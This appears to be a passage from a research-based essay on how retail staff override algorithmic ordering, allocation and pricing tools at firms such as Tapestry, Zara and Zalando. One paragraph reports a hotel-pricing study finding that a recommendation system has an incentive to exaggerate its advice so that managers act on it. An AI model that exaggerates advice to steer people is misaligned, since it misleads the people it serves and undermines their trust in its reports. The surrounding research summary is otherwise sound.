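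### A regular pattern can also be a mistake

People can make bad decisions consistently. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* covers 20,787 decisions about packaged meat and ready meals in three stores of an upmarket European supermarket chain. Staff were more likely to cut an automatic order if the product had recently sold out, the opposite of what one would expect. After allowing for other influences, a stockout in the previous week raised the probability of a cut by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 8.6%.

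The likely reason is that the staff mistook sales for demand. Suppose a shop sells five lasagnes a day but runs out after two days, with two days to go until the next delivery. It records sales of 10 over the four days, although customers wanted 20. The software can estimate the missing sales from the rate before the stockout, so it orders 20. An employee who sees only the 10 sales may think 20 is far too many and cut the order to 12, and the shop will run out again.

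Such cuts did considerable harm. When staff cut an order after a recent stockout, the estimated probability of another stockout was 37%, compared with 15% when they cut one with no recent stockout. The staff had little incentive to order too few, since they received fixed salaries and a bonus based on the store's annual profit. But they couldn't see how the software made its calculations, and its screen showed past sales. Showing the estimated lost sales next to the order might have prevented some of these mistakes, but the study didn't test this.

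It used records from two other stores to simulate three rules for blocking cuts. Staff there had made 842 cuts, of which 154 led to a stockout.

| Cuts that the rule blocks | Number blocked | Stockouts prevented | Change in profit | Change in holding costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Made after a recent stockout | 128 | 51 | +1.05% | +1.02% |

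Profit on these products was about four times the holding costs, so a 1% rise in profit was worth roughly as much as a 4% fall in holding costs. Blocking the small cuts prevented the most stockouts but lost money, because most of those cuts had reduced stock without causing a stockout. Blocking cuts made after a recent stockout gave the best result. About 40% of those cuts had led to a stockout, compared with 20% of the small cuts and 15% of the large ones.

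This rule lets staff make 85% of their cuts, including those based on what they learn from customers. It could block a good decision, for example if a product sold out because of a one-off party. The simulation assumed that customers didn't buy a similar product when the one they wanted was out of stock, so it may have overstated the benefit of preventing stockouts.

### When managers follow the wrong recommendations

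Convenience-store managers face the same choice between a tool's order and their own. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) worked with a chain that introduced a recommendation system in only some of its shops. The system raised reorder points, the stock levels at which a shop places a new order. Ordering earlier makes a shop less likely to run out while it waits for a delivery.

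*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* summarises a field experiment on how managers departed from a system's ordering recommendations. Managers often overrode recommendations both to order and to wait. When they followed a recommendation to order, they tended to order more than the recommended amount.

Managers were most likely to follow the system when its forecasts were least accurate, and least likely when they were most accurate. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* calls this a compliance trap. The pattern may arise because managers rely on the system when demand is hard to predict and on their own judgment when it seems easy. A manager might ignore a reliable recommendation for milk, which sells steadily, but accept a poor one for ice cream during changeable weather. Overall adherence can therefore look reasonable even when managers rely on the system in the wrong cases.

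The experiment's explanation is behavioural bias, whereas van Donselaar and colleagues found sensible reasons for the supermarket managers' changes. Both explanations could be right, since the managers worked in different shops with different software. A manager who orders extra milk could be biased, or could be saving staff a second delivery. To tell a bias from a goal missing from its software, a company has to measure the costs the software leaves out as well as the stock and sales it already records.

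### Limiting the number of overrides

A company that can't tell good overrides from bad ones in advance can limit how many overrides its workers make. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, a randomised trial with 553 workers who restocked vending machines for a large Chinese retailer. Some workers had to follow the algorithm, some could override it freely, and some could reduce its recommended quantities for at most two products per machine.

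Compared with no overrides, unlimited overrides cut stock by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. With a limit of two overrides, stock fell by 1.28% with no loss of sales. Zhao and colleagues found that workers with a limit made better choices about which products to override. Workers with only two overrides have a reason to save them for the cases where they are most confident.

A limit on the number of overrides differs from the limits Dietvorst and colleagues tested in Study 2, which restricted the size of every change. It lets a worker with important news about one product act on it, while discouraging many small changes to the rest. Two overrides may be too few on a day when a worker has good reason to change ten products, for example because the school next to the machine has closed for the summer. An input override would suit that case better.

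The gains from the limit were largest for experienced workers, for products on which workers had strong incentives and for products in their growth stage. Both vending-machine workers and car-parts buyers were most useful when a product was still new.

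## Tapestry's stock allocators and the model they could understand

The supermarket staff who cut orders after a stockout couldn't see how the software had calculated them. Showing them the calculation might not have helped. Stock allocators at Tapestry, the American company that owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, did worse with a model they could understand than with one they couldn't.

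### Two models for the same decision

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with two models that recommended how many units of a product to send to each store. One was interpretable, meaning that a user can follow how it gets from inputs to output, and took a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The other was a machine-learning model that used patterns in 16 weeks of sales, along with information such as promotions and holidays. According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the allocators received advice from the first model for half of their decisions and from the second for the other half. Both models gave advice that conflicted with the allocators' initial judgments.

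The allocators accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often. According to MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?*, reviewing the simple model's workings led them to overrule it only "sometimes". Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer units sold and lower revenue. Brown gives only the direction of these differences. Their size matters because a 0.1% drop in revenue would hardly justify hiding a formula from staff, while a 5% drop might justify a good deal of retraining.

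DeStefano and colleagues had to compare cases where the two models performed similarly, because the machine-learning model had much more information than the simple one, a three-week average. In the week before a holiday, for example, the machine-learning model might recommend 25 handbags and the simple model 14. If the store then sells 25, the machine-learning model's better result isn't evidence of how allocators treated either model, because they could have followed both exactly. In an ordinary week, both models might recommend 14. Results should be about the same if allocators follow both, so worse results with the simple model would probably come from the changes allocators made to its recommendations.

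### Correcting a formula that looks simple

To find out why allocators preferred the model they understood less, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten who made allocation decisions, two managers and two who had developed the algorithms. One explanation from the interviews is what the researchers call overconfident troubleshooting, in which people reject an interpretable model's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand a complex process. Brown reports that allocators often made up a story to connect the model's inputs with its output, and overruled the model because of that story.

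Suppose a store sold 6, 10 and then 20 handbags in the last three weeks, and the model gives those weeks weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. (Tapestry's real weights may differ.) The recommendation is

0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 14.2,

or 14 handbags. The allocator thinks this is too many and can see at once where it comes from, because last week's sales account for 10 of the 14. There was a street festival outside the store that week. The allocator decides that the store would otherwise have sold 10 handbags again, puts 10 in place of the 20, gets 9.2 and sends 9.

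The arithmetic is right, but the formula contains nothing to support the guess that the festival sold ten handbags. The order depends heavily on that guess:

| Sales the festival caused | Last week's sales without it | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | 18 | 13 |
| 6 | 14 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |

Suppose the festival caused only two of the sales, and the handbag was becoming popular. The next week, customers want 15. The store would have missed one sale with 14 in stock, but it misses six with 9. At $300 a handbag, the allocator's correction costs $1,500 in revenue. The allocator was right that the festival had raised sales, but the festival's effect justified cutting the order by only one handbag, and the allocator cut it by five.

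If the machine-learning model had recommended the same 14, the allocator might still have remembered the festival, but would have had no 20 to cross out and no way to tell whether the model had already allowed for an unusual week. Typing in 9 was a guess with the simple model too, but with the machine-learning model it would have felt like one.

Understanding the formula still helps when the allocator has reliable information. If the store manager had counted ten handbags sold to festival visitors, nine would have been a sensible order, and following the model would probably have left about five handbags unsold.

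### What else differed between the models

Besides being harder to understand, the machine-learning model used better information, and the allocators knew that colleagues had helped develop and test it. Any of these differences could have made them accept it more often.

Allocators may have overridden the simple model more often partly because it used less information. An allocator who knows that a promotion starts on Friday knows something that the three-week average ignores but the machine-learning model may already include, so even a sensible allocator would override the simple model more often. This can't be the whole explanation, because the overrides should then have improved the results. But allocators may have correctly identified what the simple model lacked and misjudged how much it mattered. In that case, a fuller model that was just as easy to inspect might have given them fewer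 reasons to override it.

Comparing only cases of similar performance doesn't fully solve this problem. Allocators could have seen the machine-learning model do better around holidays and then trusted it for the rest of the year. Two models can also be equally accurate on average but make different mistakes. A three-week average jumps after one unusual week, and an allocator who has seen it send 30 scarves to a store after a cold snap will probably watch it closely from then on.

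To separate the effects, Tapestry could have shown the formula to half of the allocators who used the three-week average and given the others only the recommended number. Both groups would have received the same recommendations, so any consistent difference in acceptance would have come from seeing the formula. Similarly, it could have told only half of the machine-learning model's users that colleagues had tested the model. Both comparisons would have been difficult to set up, because allocators may recognise a three-week average without any explanation, and in most offices people know who worked on the new software.

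DeStefano and colleagues limit their finding to situations that decision makers see as highly uncertain, and they don't claim that people generally distrust what they understand. Those situations may not include a plain black wallet that sells steadily all year. According to Brown, the researchers also attribute the higher acceptance to a combination of allocators' inability to question the model and their colleagues' involvement.

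### The same predictions with and without a formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues isolated the effect of seeing a model's formula. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and the same predicted prices, but only some of them saw the model's formula. The model used either two of the facts, floor area and number of bathrooms, or all eight.

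For each apartment in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-fact model and no formula. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people using it, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

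The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed the $350,000. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model made larger errors than people without one, and those who saw the formula did worse than those who didn't.

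The later experiments changed the task to find out why:

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Correcting the model's large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse with the formula |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Worse with the formula |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants made their own estimates before hearing about the model | People with the formula did better than in experiments 1 and 2 |
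| 4 | 800 | Some participants saw a text pointing out unusual layouts | Worse with the formula, but almost no difference for people who saw the text |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people with the formula had so much to read that they overlooked the odd layouts. When they went back over the first two experiments, they found that people who saw the eight-fact formula did worst. They were poor at guessing the model's predictions, departed further from them on ordinary apartments and made larger errors. But too much detail probably doesn't explain what happened at Tapestry, where the formula used only three weeks of sales.

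The apartment experiments make it less likely that seeing the formula alone caused the lower acceptance at Tapestry. Their two-fact formula was about as simple as Tapestry's three-week average, and seeing it didn't make people follow the model less. But the participants were members of the public with no professional experience to draw on, while an allocator has seen many festivals and can easily think of a reason why a number is wrong.

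*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) suggests how such experience might matter. People bring simple beliefs about causes to a prediction, for example that borrowers with low incomes are more likely to default. An explanation can sharpen the conflict between these beliefs and the algorithm's apparent reasoning. The handbag allocator believes that festivals sell handbags, and can easily see from the formula that the model doesn't account for festivals.

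A fair test of interpretability therefore has to account for what people believed beforehand and how much reliance the available information justifies, as *On Interpretability and Overreliance* argues. At Tapestry, it would help to know how far each recommendation was from the allocator's initial estimate. If the three-week average usually differed from that estimate by six handbags and the machine-learning model by only two, allocators might have overruled the average more often even with both calculations hidden.

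Tapestry's sales and stockouts are more useful evidence than a trust questionnaire would have been, because people's stated trust in a model can differ from how they use it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were slightly more confident in the model than people with the eight-fact model and no formula, but they followed it no more closely. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) notes that earlier experiments had concentrated on interpretability, trust and satisfaction, with little work on whether people made better decisions.

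### Trusting a model that colleagues have tested

The second explanation from the Tapestry interviews is social proof, or taking guidance from what other people do when a situation is unclear. Allocators couldn't question the machine-learning model's reasoning, but they were less uncertain about its advice because they knew that colleagues with similar knowledge and experience had helped develop and test it.

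A check by an experienced colleague can be a sensible reason to trust a model, even for allocators who will never understand its calculations. Someone who has allocated handbags for ten years may know that one store's sales look low every August because it closes for repairs, and can catch mistakes that a developer would miss.

But a colleague's approval applies to the model as a whole, while the allocator has to decide how many handbags to send to one store. If the testers tried the model on last year's handbags, their approval is weak evidence about a new design with no sales history. Social proof could also make people accept a bad model, for example if the testers didn't want to disappoint the colleagues who had built it. A company can help allocators know when to be careful by telling them which products the testers tried and where the model failed.

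The evidence for social proof is also weaker than the evidence that allocators accepted the machine-learning model more often. It comes from interviews the researchers held to explain a result they already had. People don't always know why they accepted a recommendation, and it is more comfortable to say that a colleague had tested the model than to admit to rushing because many stores were left to do.

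### Evidence that would expose an error

Seeing a formula lets people work out how a model reached its number, but they may be unable to tell whether the number is wrong. The handbag allocator needed to know how many sales the festival had caused. Sales at similar stores with no festival nearby would help, because if they had also doubled, the festival probably wasn't the cause. Daily sales would help too. If the festival lasted two days and the handbag sold just as well on the other five days of the week, the allocator should have left most of the order alone.

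The text in the fourth apartment experiment similarly drew participants' attention to the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms that made the prediction doubtful, although they could already see both numbers. A stock tool could mark recommendations that depend mainly on one unusual week, though allocators would soon ignore the mark if it appeared on every third product.

People can also find errors by looking at past results. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust?* describes a study in which feedback on how predictions turned out affected people's trust and performance more than interpretability did.

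Allocators would need feedback that includes missed sales. Otherwise, an order of 9 handbags that sold out would look perfect even if more would have sold. It could also help to show allocators an estimate of what each quantity would earn before they decide. Zara gave its price managers a revenue display for a similar purpose.

A company can also give people a procedure for disagreeing with a model. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in lending in which structured disagreement reduced costly rejections of loan applicants without significantly increasing risky approvals. The improvement came from correcting particular cases of conflict, not from approving more loans overall. Under a similar procedure at Tapestry, an allocator who wants to send 9 handbags instead of 14 might have to write down how many sales the festival caused, then check a store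 that had no festival.

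## Price managers at Zara and in a 12-country experiment

Allocators at Tapestry could follow more of the calculation in one model than in the other. Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, kept its pricing tool's calculations the same and changed which results its price managers saw.

### How Zara cuts prices in a clearance sale

Twice a year, Zara holds a clearance sale of about ten weeks to sell what is left of a season's clothes. In each country, one manager sets the prices with the help of a small pricing committee and usually revises them every week. The managers don't price each product separately. Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, explain that shop staff have to find every garment and stick a new price on its tag, so separate prices would take too much work and cause too many mistakes.

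Managers instead price whole sets of products. A product group, such as women's blazers or basic skirts, contains 20 to 350 products. Products in a group that had the same price during the season form a cluster, and a manager can give several neighbouring clusters a single clearance price. For example, €19.99 skirts might drop to €9.99, while skirts priced at €24.99, €29.99 and €35.99 all drop to €19.99.

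Zara's rules make a hasty price cut hard to correct. A clearance price can never go up, and a skirt that cost more during the season can't become cheaper than one that cost less. Once two clusters have the same price, they must share every later price.

### The pilot in Belgium and Ireland

Zara's tool forecasts how many units each cluster would sell at each permitted price. It then searches for the prices that bring in the most revenue over the rest of the sale, including what wholesale buyers will pay for the leftovers.

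Caro and Gallien, who developed the tool with Zara, tested it from January to March 2009, during the clearance sale for the 2008 autumn and winter season. In Belgium, Zara used the tool for 12 groups of more classic women's clothes and kept the old method for eight groups aimed at younger women. It did the reverse in Ireland and used the old method for everything in seven other Western European countries. Caro and Gallien could therefore account for differences between countries and between groups when they compared the two methods.

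Zara judges a sale by its revenue as a percentage of what the same stock would have earned at full price. The tool raised this figure by 2.7 percentage points in Belgium and 2.6 in Ireland. The figure is usually about 50%, so revenue rose by about 5.3%. Caro and Gallien report 5.8% because they leave out one Irish group for which managers had often rejected the tool's prices.

The pilot tested the tool together with the pricing committee and country managers, who had to approve its prices and nearly always did. The main exception was the Irish group, whose managers thought one recommended price was too high and used a lower one. The tool then overestimated sales at the lower price by 35%. The managers concluded that it had been overestimating demand all along, and in the following weeks they rejected its prices whenever these differed from their own. Like the participants in the experiments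 by Dietvorst and colleagues, they lost confidence after seeing an error. Caro and Gallien had to work hard to shift the discussion in pricing meetings from forecast errors to revenue, which the tool could raise even with imperfect forecasts.

### Why selling everything can earn less

Before the tool arrived, managers divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sales to estimate when it would run out. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that managers usually cut a price if they expected the stock to outlast the sale, and that most aimed to sell at least 90% of it.

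This rule can lower revenue. Suppose shops have 240 skirts, four weeks of the sale left, and a wholesale buyer who will pay €2 for each leftover skirt. At €20, the shops sell 50 a week, so the stock would last 4.8 weeks and the rule calls for a price cut.

| | Keep the price at €20 | Cut it to €15 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly sales | 50 | 60 |
| Sold in four weeks | 200 | 240 |
| Left over | 40 | 0 |
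| Total revenue | €4,080 | €3,600 |

The cut clears the stock but costs Zara €480. The rule works better when demand is weaker. If the shops sold only 30 skirts a week at €20, keeping the price would bring in €2,640, and the cut would earn €960 more. The rule recommends a cut in both cases because it is based on how long the stock will last and doesn't account for how customers will respond to a lower price.

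The pilot showed the same conflict. Zara sold 80% of its clothes for younger women in Ireland, where the tool set the prices, and 90% in Belgium, where people set them. The tool still raised revenue in Ireland, mainly by cutting prices less.

Managers also used to merge clusters quickly to have fewer prices to decide. This saved time, but they could then no longer price those clusters separately for the rest of the sale. In the pilot, a wider range of prices brought in more revenue.

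### What managers did after the rollout

Zara extended the tool to more countries from 2010 and expected managers to follow it willingly because their incentive pay rose with revenue. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers had to use the tool but could override it. Where another company ran the stores as a franchise, its managers could ignore the tool.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed seven clearance sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013, covering 20 groups of women's clothes and, by the end, 84 countries. They explain the overrides using only the winter 2010 sale, because Zara later changed the tool's screen. In that sale, managers of company-owned stores followed 61.0% of the recommendations and franchise managers followed 46.4%. Both groups set prices below the recommendation more often than above it. Managers often cut prices that the tool had advised leaving unchanged.

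The table shows how two circumstances changed managers' behaviour. The size of a departure is the difference from the recommended price, as a percentage of that price.

| | Company-owned stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| **Average chance of departing from a recommendation** | 39.0% | 53.6% |
| Each extra week until stock runs out | +0.91 points | +0.98 points |
| Each extra price to set in a group | +2.64 points | −1.50 points |
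| **Average size of departure** | 11.6% | 17.2% |
| Each extra week until stock runs out | +1.25 points | +0.90 points |
| Each extra price to set in a group | +2.62 points | −0.87 points (could be chance) |

These effects are in percentage points. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also give them as percentages of the averages, which makes them look larger. For example, an extra week of stock in company-owned stores raises the chance of a departure by 2.3%, from 39.0% to 39.9%. Ten extra weeks would add only about nine points if the effect stayed constant.

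Managers were more likely to reject the tool's price when the old rule called for a price cut, which fits with their acting out of habit. But they may also have had a good reason, because old stock takes up space that the shops need for the new collection. The tool accounted for this only indirectly, by limiting the number of different prices. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca doubt that the tool's goal conflicted with the managers' incentives, because both depended on revenue. New clothes bring in revenue too, though, so clearing old stock early could have been sensible even for a manager who cared only about revenue.

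The effect of workload is harder to interpret. At the start of the winter 2010 sale, a manager had over 200 prices to review across the 20 groups. Managers of company-owned stores overrode the tool more when a group had more prices, and they typically left the group with one price fewer than the tool recommended. Franchise managers overrode it slightly less in such groups, perhaps leaving the complicated cases to the tool. The managers of company-owned stores all worked at Zara's headquarters in Spain, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that they may have felt a need to prove themselves to their colleagues, though this can't be tested with the data.

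Effort can also stop managers from acting on advice they agree with. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* examines hotel pricing and finds signs that changing a price takes managers a lot of effort, which gives a recommendation system an incentive to exaggerate. If a room costs €100 and the best price is €110, a manager may not bother to change it, but might act on a recommendation of €125. The paper estimates that hotels would earn more if they let the system set prices alone, even though they would lose the managers' knowledge of their rooms.

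### Two changes to the screen

The tool's screen copied the layout of the old weekly reports and still displayed the run-out time prominently. It also forecast revenue for the recommended price and for any price a manager typed instead. Managers could see these forecasts from the start, but many still preferred their own price.

In summer 2011, Zara added the revenue measure from the pilot, so that managers could see how each product group had done so far in the sale. In summer 2012, it added the same manager's figure for that group in the same week of the previous year. A manager can judge a score of 46 more easily when the screen also shows last year's 43.

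Showing the revenue measure alone had no significant effect on adherence. After Zara added the previous year's figure, adherence in franchise stores, which had started at 46.4% in winter 2010, rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to company-owned stores. Adherence in company-owned stores changed little. Adjusted for managers' experience with the tool, it was about 2 points lower after the 2011 change and fell another 1.5 points after the 2012 change, though the second fall could have been due to chance. Average adherence across all countries was still below 70% at the end.

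The quarter of franchise managers who had followed the tool least increased their adherence by 15.3 points, while the quarter who had followed it most reduced theirs by 4.7. The new figure may have helped most where managers had resisted most, but some of the difference could be because people with unusually low or high scores in one period tend to move towards the average in the next, even if nothing else changes. This tendency would not explain the average rise.

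Zara changed the screen for every manager at the same time, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to use the company-owned stores as a comparison group. The managers of those stores had helped to design the changes and may have responded to them too, in which case the true effect is larger than 9.5 points. The effect could also be smaller, if franchise managers were catching up for other reasons. By summer 2012, franchise managers had had two sales to get used to the revenue measure, so some of the rise may be a delayed effect of the first change.

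Revenue improved between winter 2010 and winter 2013, but Zara disguised the exact figures, and other things changed in those three years. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who departed from the tool more often earned less revenue. Their overrides may not have caused this, because a country where the clothes sold badly would have had both lower revenue and more leftover stock, and leftover stock made managers override the tool.

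### Blocking price cuts at Zalando

In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tested overrides at Zalando, an online fashion retailer that operates in 25 European countries. Zalando's algorithm sets a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. The resulting price takes effect unless a category manager, who specialises in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, replaces it with a lower one. Managers overrode about 7% of prices, on products that brought in about 15% of revenue.

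Category managers may notice a new fashion before it appears in the sales data. But they choose one discount for all countries, while the algorithm can choose a different one for each. If sandals sell slowly in a cool Swedish summer, a manager might discount them by 40% everywhere, including in Italy, where customers would have bought them at 10% off.

The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, Huelden and colleagues included only the half of overrides that looked worst. They judged each override by using the algorithm's forecasts to compare the profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. They then blocked the overrides for randomly chosen clusters of similar products, without telling the category managers.

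The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The table shows how blocking affected the products whose prices managers wanted to change. Huelden and colleagues report price effects on a logarithmic scale, and the table gives them as percentages.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
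|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 countries, worse half only | +35.7% | −65.2% | −60.3% | +236.5% |
| Eight countries, all | +15.4% | −39.4% | −38.1% | −12.7% (could be chance) |
| Eight countries, worse half | +14.9% | −26.9% | −20.9% | +10.5% (could be chance) |
| Eight countries, better half | +15.5% | −49.6% | −51.2% | −32.1% |

The overrides in the better half clearly helped. When Zalando blocked them, profit on the affected products was about a third lower. Across all 650,000 products, most of which nobody had tried to reprice, blocking overrides reduced units sold by 5.5% but had no clear effect on revenue or profit.

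The 237% rise in profit is less impressive than it looks because profit on these products was low to begin with. In one half of the sample, they were losing money on average while the overrides were in force. In the eight-country experiment, blocking a comparable group of overrides, the worse half, raised profit by only about 10%, which could have been chance. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear result to the smaller sample, which explains the uncertainty but not why the estimate is so much lower. The experiments covered different countries and periods, and since Zalando didn't publish profits in euros, it's impossible to tell how much of the gap between the two results comes from the low starting point.

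Fifteen days is also a short time to judge a price cut. When Zalando blocked the overrides in 12 countries, it sold 65% fewer units of the affected products, so it had much more stock left at the end. If it later had to discount that stock steeply, it would have lost some of the extra profit. Category managers often cut prices because they think the company has too much of a product, and most of the benefit can come after the experiment ends.

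The best overrides were those that the algorithm's own forecasts supported. Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm didn't choose these lower prices itself because Zalando limits how far it can change a price in a week and how large a discount it can give, since its forecasts are less reliable for unusual prices. Category managers can go beyond these limits. There is more reason to trust a large cut when both the manager and the forecast support it than when only one does. The experiments didn't test this explanation, but they do suggest a practical rule of allowing an override only if the forecast predicts a good result.

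Zalando also lets people influence prices through an input override. In *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*, a talk about the system, Gouttes (2024) explains that pricing managers are responsible for each country's financial targets and may know about things missing from the data, such as a competitor's advertising campaign. They used to enter the targets, and the optimiser tried to meet them all together. This took a lot of computing, and sometimes no set of prices could meet every target. Managers now choose one number for each country to set the balance between immediate revenue and long-term profit, and the algorithm recalculates the discounts.

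That number has no everyday meaning, so Zalando gives managers a chart showing the financial result it predicts for each value. Zara had a similar problem with its revenue score. Managers seemed to use the score only after they had something to compare it with.

### Salespeople and models of their own pricing

Habit lowered revenue at Zara, but a computer can also make good use of people's habits, as it did with the supermarket managers' orders. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer worked with an American metals retailer whose 17 salespeople quoted prices to business customers. They used about 140,000 earlier pricing decisions to build a model of each salesperson, which predicted the profit margin that person would usually charge, given the customer and the order's cost and weight. The models had no information that the salespeople lacked, but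 they had the advantage that a good mood or a memorable phone call didn't affect their predictions.

In an eight-day trial, salespeople first entered their own price. For a random 60% of quotes, they then received an email with their model's price and could accept it, edit their own or keep their own unchanged. For the rest, the email only asked them to confirm or edit their price, so a reminder to reconsider couldn't alone explain any difference. Average profit per product quoted was $105.11 with the recommendation and $94.16 without it, which Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer report as an 11% gain. The gain came from customers accepting more quotes, not from higher profit on accepted quotes.

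The recommendations changed surprisingly few prices. Salespeople moved towards the model's price in 19.5% of cases when they saw it and in 14.1% when they didn't. Where salespeople left their prices unchanged, customers accepted 52% of them in the group with recommendations and 45% in the other group, even though a recommendation can't improve a price that nobody changes. Salespeople may have changed their weaker quotes and left the stronger ones, but too few changed their prices for this to explain the whole difference. Some of the 11% may therefore be due to chance.

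The salespeople gave familiar reasons for refusing to follow the model. One reported having already thought hard about the price, and many said the model might suit their colleagues but their own customers were different. They were also less likely to follow it after a day when customers had accepted many of their quotes, which Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer interpret as a sign of overconfidence.

Salespeople were sometimes right to rely on their own judgment. In simulations based on past quotes, using the models for every quote raised expected profit by 4.9% over the salespeople's own prices. A system that assigned each quote to either the model or the salesperson, based on which was predicted to earn more, raised it by 7.8%. It tended to assign salespeople the complicated orders, such as those with many items or metal that needed cutting. The simulations rely on estimates of how customers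 would have responded, so they are weaker evidence than a trial, but they suggest that a company can sometimes decide in advance whether a model or a salesperson should set a price, rather than leaving that choice to the salesperson.

### What each study can show about an override

Zara's records can help explain why managers overrode the tool, but they can't show whether a particular override lost money. The main evidence that the tool's prices were better comes from a pilot in which managers made few changes to them.

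The metals trial measured the value of showing salespeople a recommendation, so its result combines the effects of good advice, bad advice and advice they ignored. At Zalando, as in the car-parts trials, whether an override took effect was random, so the difference in profit directly estimates what the overrides were worth over the period.

None of these studies measured how overrides affect what an algorithm learns. Gouttes explains that Zalando doesn't offer large discounts on bestsellers, so its forecasting model has no data on how customers would respond to them. The model has to extrapolate, possibly from products that sold badly. A category manager who cuts the price of a popular shirt might lose money that week but provide data the model would otherwise lack. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises a theoretical analysis of this effect, which found that early overrides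 are useful mainly because they improve what the algorithm learns, and later ones mainly when they correct its mistakes. Overrides have to differ enough from the algorithm's own choices to add information, but they do more harm than good if they are too biased.

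## Fashion buyers who set the limits of an assortment algorithm

Buyers at an American online clothing retailer had many more ways to steer their algorithm than Zalando's pricing managers, who steer theirs with one number for each country. The buyers could require a certain share of red jeans, for example, or of clothes from one supplier. The algorithm then worked out which styles to stock in the rest of the assortment and how many of each.

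*The Algorithm and the Org Chart* (Valentine, Pratt and colleagues, 2024) is an ethnography of this retailer, based on watching people at work over a long period. The researchers call the company AlgoCo. It sends customers clothes chosen to suit their style, and they return what they don't want.

### Ten months inside the company

Valentine worked at AlgoCo for 10 months, starting in 2017, as an unpaid programme manager in the department that developed its algorithms. She took no part in the technical work. She attended the data scientists' meetings, watched buyers test the new tool, and shadowed one buyer and her planner, including on a buying trip to New York. A year later she returned for a month and saw buyers use the tool with no data scientists in the room.

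She could therefore observe what people did before, during and after the tool's introduction. But she belonged to the department building it, so some buyers may have been reluctant to complain to her. The study also had no comparison group, which makes it better at showing how people used the tool than at measuring its effect.

Before they had the tool, buyers and planners worked in spreadsheets. About six months before each season, executives decided how many items to buy and what results to aim for, and managers divided both among departments, teams and finally individual buyers. *“Rolling Up the Leaf Node” To New Levels of Analysis* (Valentine and Hinds, 2021), an earlier paper on the same fieldwork, gives a simplified example in which the company buys 600,000 items and one buyer is responsible for 20,000 pairs of plus-size jeans.

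One of the main targets was the keep rate, the number of times customers kept an item divided by the number of times AlgoCo sent it out. The buyer had a sense of coming trends, and the planner moved quantities between styles, colours and suppliers to see whether the buyer's ideas would meet the targets. The calculations could take weeks, and the buyer and planner usually had only one plan in mind.

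### How the tool worked

With the new tool, a buyer chose a measure to maximise, such as the keep rate, and entered the number of items to buy and any constraints. For example, the buyer could require that one supplier provide 30% of the items or that 70% of the jeans be bootcut. Within seconds, the tool recommended styles and quantities and predicted the plan's results. Buyers could save several plans and compare them.

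In a simple version of this problem, the tool chooses a quantity q for each style, with a predicted keep rate k, to maximise

(k₁q₁ + k₂q₂ + k₃q₃ + …) / (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + …)

within the buyer's constraints. If the only constraint is the total number of items, the best answer is to put everything into the style with the highest keep rate. A buyer of plus-size woven clothes got almost exactly this result in her first test. The tool wanted to put 10,000 units into a style that she thought "isn't even that good". Buyers found this comical and considered it a big failure. A data scientist explained that the tool would always do this unless the buyer asked for some variety, and that choosing the variety was where she could be creative.

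The buyers had a good reason to object even if they cared only about the keep rate. The formula assumes that customers are as likely to keep the ten-thousandth unit of a style as the first. AlgoCo would presumably send a style first to the customers it suited best, so the keep rate would probably fall as more units went out. A tool that ignores this decline overstates how much variety lowers the keep rate.

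### What a constraint costs

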